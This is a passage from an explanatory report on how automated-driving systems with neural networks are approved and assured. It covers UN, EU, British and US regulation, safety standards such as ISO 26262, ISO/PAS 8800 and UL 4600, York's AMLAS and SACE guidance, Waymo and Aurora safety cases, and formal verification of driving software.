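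The confirmatory tests give the assessor some independence. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission told other negotiators that assessors may choose scenarios based on the operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. If a manufacturer claims that its car copes with low sun, the assessor can test it in low sun. The assessor may also use simulation if the scenario is within the simulator's capabilities. But if the simulator is the manufacturer's own, an error in its camera model would distort the confirmatory test in the same way as the original one. A proposal sent to negotiators two weeks before the vote, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This would help an assessor see which tests need a real car.

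The rules compare the system with a "competent and careful" human driver but do not define that driver in numbers. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept and does not favour any one approach. The choice of approach can decide whether a car passes. At 30 metres per second, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops 22.5 metres shorter than one who reacts in 1.5 seconds. A car that stops between those two points would pass only if it were compared with the slower driver.

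The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected to this vagueness in its comments on the draft. It also complained that the draft did not define how much validation is "sufficient", although its requirements for credible simulation covered even the qualifications of individual staff. The Alliance has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but it supported the vote. Its point about sufficiency is fair, because two assessors could look at the same thousand simulated drives and disagree about whether to ask for more.

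The negotiators are still correcting the text. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from September that found requirements with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. It also summarises European Commission research on warning signs that monitoring could use before anyone is hurt. The research used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to measure how well simple quantities separated crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means that by this measure a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. The data came from human drivers, so a network that fails in less familiar ways might not show the same warning signs.

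### Proofs and neural networks under the UN rules

Published accounts of the rules do not mention formal proof, but a developer could presumably include one in the safety case. Gardner (2026) writes in *UN automated driving regulation* that approval rests on "evidence and analysis" and that no single validation method is enough. For example, a proof about a guard that enforces a safe following distance could support a claim about collisions with the car ahead, but the developer would still have to run the tests.

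The rules also seem to contain no separate requirements for end-to-end networks. In October 2026, Japan proposed that negotiators consider whether they are needed. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan listed the usual concerns: people cannot see how the network reaches a decision, it may be hard to reproduce what the car did, and accident investigators may be unable to find the cause. According to a later GlobalAutoRegs update, the common view among the governments and industry groups that replied was that Regulation No. 185 already applies to end-to-end systems in general, and that they should not be a special case. Japan still wants to examine explainability further, and the work may lead to amendments or new guidance.

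The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI by having authorities examine how a developer manages its training data, model development, testing and changes. According to the summary, this would avoid the need for product-specific AI tests and for fresh approval of model updates. Dropping approval for updates is hard to justify, because retraining can introduce faults. In the school-bus case, Waymo's own evaluation let a faulty update through. A good change-control process makes such faults less likely, but nobody can tell from the process alone whether the new weights are safe.

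### Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Like the UN rules, it combines audits with simulation, track tests and road tests. Based on European accident data, it suggests that a manufacturer could aim for at most one death in ten million hours of driving, although the manufacturer may justify a different measure. By the formula for failure-free driving, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. No manufacturer could drive that far before approval, so it has to argue from simulation and from less serious events.

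*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes many automated-driving components as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. That is somewhat misleading, because the Act leaves approved vehicles mostly to vehicle law, and most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply to them directly. However, the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Gardner expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approval, while the Act adds British authorisation, licensing of operators and checks on vehicles in use. The government still has to write much of the detail in secondary legislation and guidance.

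The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving systems, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries that back the global template must still put it through their own national process. The Alliance expects difficulties in the US process because American law requires vehicle standards to be objective and measurable. Its example is a draft clause under which the system "shall not cause collisions", with no exception for blocked sensors or the physical limits of braking.

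For now, NHTSA mainly acts after cars are on the road. It requires companies to report certain crashes, and in March 2026 it asked to extend this requirement for three years, with shorter reports (NHTSA, 2026). It can also investigate defects, and its investigations led to the recalls of Waymo's software. An American developer can therefore put a driverless car on the road without showing a federal regulator a safety case, although states may set their own conditions. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, has listed the safety case and advanced testing methods as possible chapters, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

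### Standards for a neural component

Carmakers also follow industry standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The oldest relevant standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip or a programming error. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) notes that engineers rate each hazard from A to D. A higher rating requires more rigorous development. For individual software units, the standard recommends formal verification at ratings C and D, and more strongly recommends testing against requirements at every rating.

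Some of ISO 26262's methods lose much of their value for a neural network. Under the standard, developers are expected to measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, for instance whether each branch has run in both directions. For the tiny network used earlier to explain bound propagation, tests at s = 0 and s = 1 cover every branch, because each ReLU is on in one test and off in the other, but they miss the peak between those points. In conventional code, a branch usually corresponds to a decision a programmer made, but a network's behavior depends mainly on its weights.

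A network can also miss a pedestrian while running exactly as trained, which is not a malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, where the system works as designed but the design is inadequate, as well as foreseeable misuse. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain, and look for unknown ones by testing. For a neural controller, finding the unknown hazards is harder than reducing the known ones. A proof about a condition such as fog helps only after somebody has identified that condition.

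ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. The developer has to derive the network's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and show that the training and test data suit those requirements. After testing, the developer writes an argument that the network meets its requirements, and monitors the network in use. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system, so the argument for a neural controller is one part of a larger argument.

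UL 4600, an American standard whose principal author was Philip Koopman, is organised around the safety case. It lists topics the developer must address, including how it chose its training data and what happens when the car encounters something unfamiliar. An independent assessor then checks whether the case addresses them properly. The standard sets no pass mark for the car, so the quality of the assessment depends heavily on how thorough the assessor is.

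| Standard | Place of formal proof | Place of simulation and physical tests |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Recommended for software units at levels C and D | Tests against requirements carry most of the weight |
| ISO 21448 | Optional | Both carry the weight, because the developer has to discover unknown hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | One possible way to check a network | Tests on data kept apart from the training data carry most of the weight |
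| ISO/TS 5083 | Optional | Simulation, track and road tests support claims about the whole vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Allowed if the developer justifies it | Also need justification; the standard prescribes no fixed mix |

### York's guidance on machine learning

The standards do not specify how a test result or proof about a network connects to a claim about the car. The University of York has published two guides to making this connection. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the learned component, and SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the complete vehicle.

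AMLAS has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the system. Each stage produces a piece of the safety argument. The running example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian on a crossing. The engineers first require the detector to find pedestrians near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away, then derive requirements for accuracy and robustness to image changes. AMLAS accepts both tests and formal verification in the verification stage.

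Under SACE, which covers the whole system, engineers describe where the vehicle will operate, identify hazardous situations, define how it should operate safely, and derive requirements for the system and its parts. Their argument must also cover failures, what happens when the vehicle leaves its intended conditions, and verification of the complete system. The AMLAS argument then supports the part of the case that concerns the learned component.

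The fog study from Western Michigan University shows where the AMLAS and SACE arguments meet. "The average steering deviation stays below 0.84 degrees for all blends of clear and foggy images" is a requirement on the network, so its proof belongs in the AMLAS argument. "A car whose network meets this limit stays in its lane" is a claim about the vehicle, so it needs support in the SACE argument. The second claim was the weak one, because a car could leave its lane at a given fog strength even when its network met the limit. Someone reviewing the AMLAS argument alone could easily miss this.

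End-to-end networks fit this division less well. AMLAS assumes that engineers can give the component its own requirement, such as finding pedestrians at 50 metres. If one network does everything from camera to steering, its requirement is almost the same as the vehicle's, so the component's argument has to deal with most of the difficulty. York also wrote AMLAS for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. The hallway racers learned by trial and error, so they fall outside that original scope.

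### What Waymo and Aurora have published

Waymo has published the fullest account of how a developer decides that driving software is ready. Waymo's stated goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase also used in the UN rules. It groups hazards into three kinds: architectural, such as a sensor without a backup; behavioural, such as pulling into too small a gap; and operational, such as a passenger opening a door into traffic.

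Waymo's published criteria for releasing new software include performance in collision-avoidance tests, predicted crash risk and compliance with traffic rules. The collision-avoidance tests compare the software with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watching the conflict. In a 2022 study, Waymo's researchers simulated both in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which the car had to respond to somebody else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software 75%.

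A model driver that is always attentive is a demanding benchmark, because few real drivers are. It also gives "competent and careful" a definite meaning, which the UN rules leave to the manufacturer. But the set of crashes was small, and the software and the model driver both ran in Waymo's simulations, so a flaw in the reconstructions could favour one over the other.

Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo assess each claim in a safety case by checking whether the company has a written process that would support the claim and, separately, whether it has applied that process. A company could score well on one check and badly on the other. For the claim that every release passes the collision-avoidance tests, the first check looks at the test procedure and the second at the results for the current release.

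Before a release, Waymo relies mainly on simulation, which it checks with track tests and supervised driving. Afterwards, the driverless fleet provides the crash record. Waymo's published criteria do not require a formal proof about its driving networks. They also omit many of the numerical thresholds and most of the results, so outsiders can judge the method but cannot check whether a particular release met the criteria.

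Aurora has published the structure of its safety case for self-driving trucks. Five claims support the top-level claim that the vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads: the vehicle drives proficiently, it fails safely, the company keeps improving it, it resists misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Trustworthiness depends on management and culture, which neither a proof nor a simulation can establish. Like Waymo, Aurora keeps most of the evidence internal.

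### Formal methods on conventional driving software

Engineers have used formal proof on real driving software in which people wrote the decision rules. In a 2019 case study, Yuvaraj Selvaraj and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden worked with industry to apply three techniques to decision-making code then in development for an automated car. The first treats the software as a machine with a limited number of states and checks which sequences of events are possible. The second, model checking, explores all the states of a model. The third proves properties of the program code itself. The techniques differed in how much work they took and in what they could establish, so an engineer has to decide which property to check before choosing a tool.

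Building the models by hand was slow and error-prone. In later work, the Chalmers team had an algorithm build a model of a driving module. The algorithm runs the module on chosen sequences of inputs, records the outputs and constructs a state diagram that would explain them. If the diagram predicts a wrong output on a further test, the algorithm corrects the diagram. The resulting model is based on the program's behaviour rather than an engineer's memory of how the program works, though it can still be wrong about behaviour nobody has tested.

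The team also examined how a faulty controller can pass a safety proof. In differential dynamic logic, the language of the highway proof, an engineer can write an assumption as a condition that every run must meet. The proof doesn't cover runs that break it. Suppose the model assumes that the car never travels faster than 30 metres per second, and a faulty controller accelerates past that speed before the car hits something. The proof doesn't cover the crash because the run broke the assumption, even though the controller caused the violation. Selvaraj and colleagues worked out conditions that rule out two errors of this general kind, and illustrated them with a safety controller for automated driving.

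This work relies on proof for the decision logic, but the car's sensors and motion still need other evidence. The same checks on assumptions would be useful for a guard around a neural network. The algorithm that builds models is harder to transfer because it works on a module with a modest number of distinct inputs and states, such as "lane change requested" or "lane change aborted". A network that steers from camera images has no comparable set of states.
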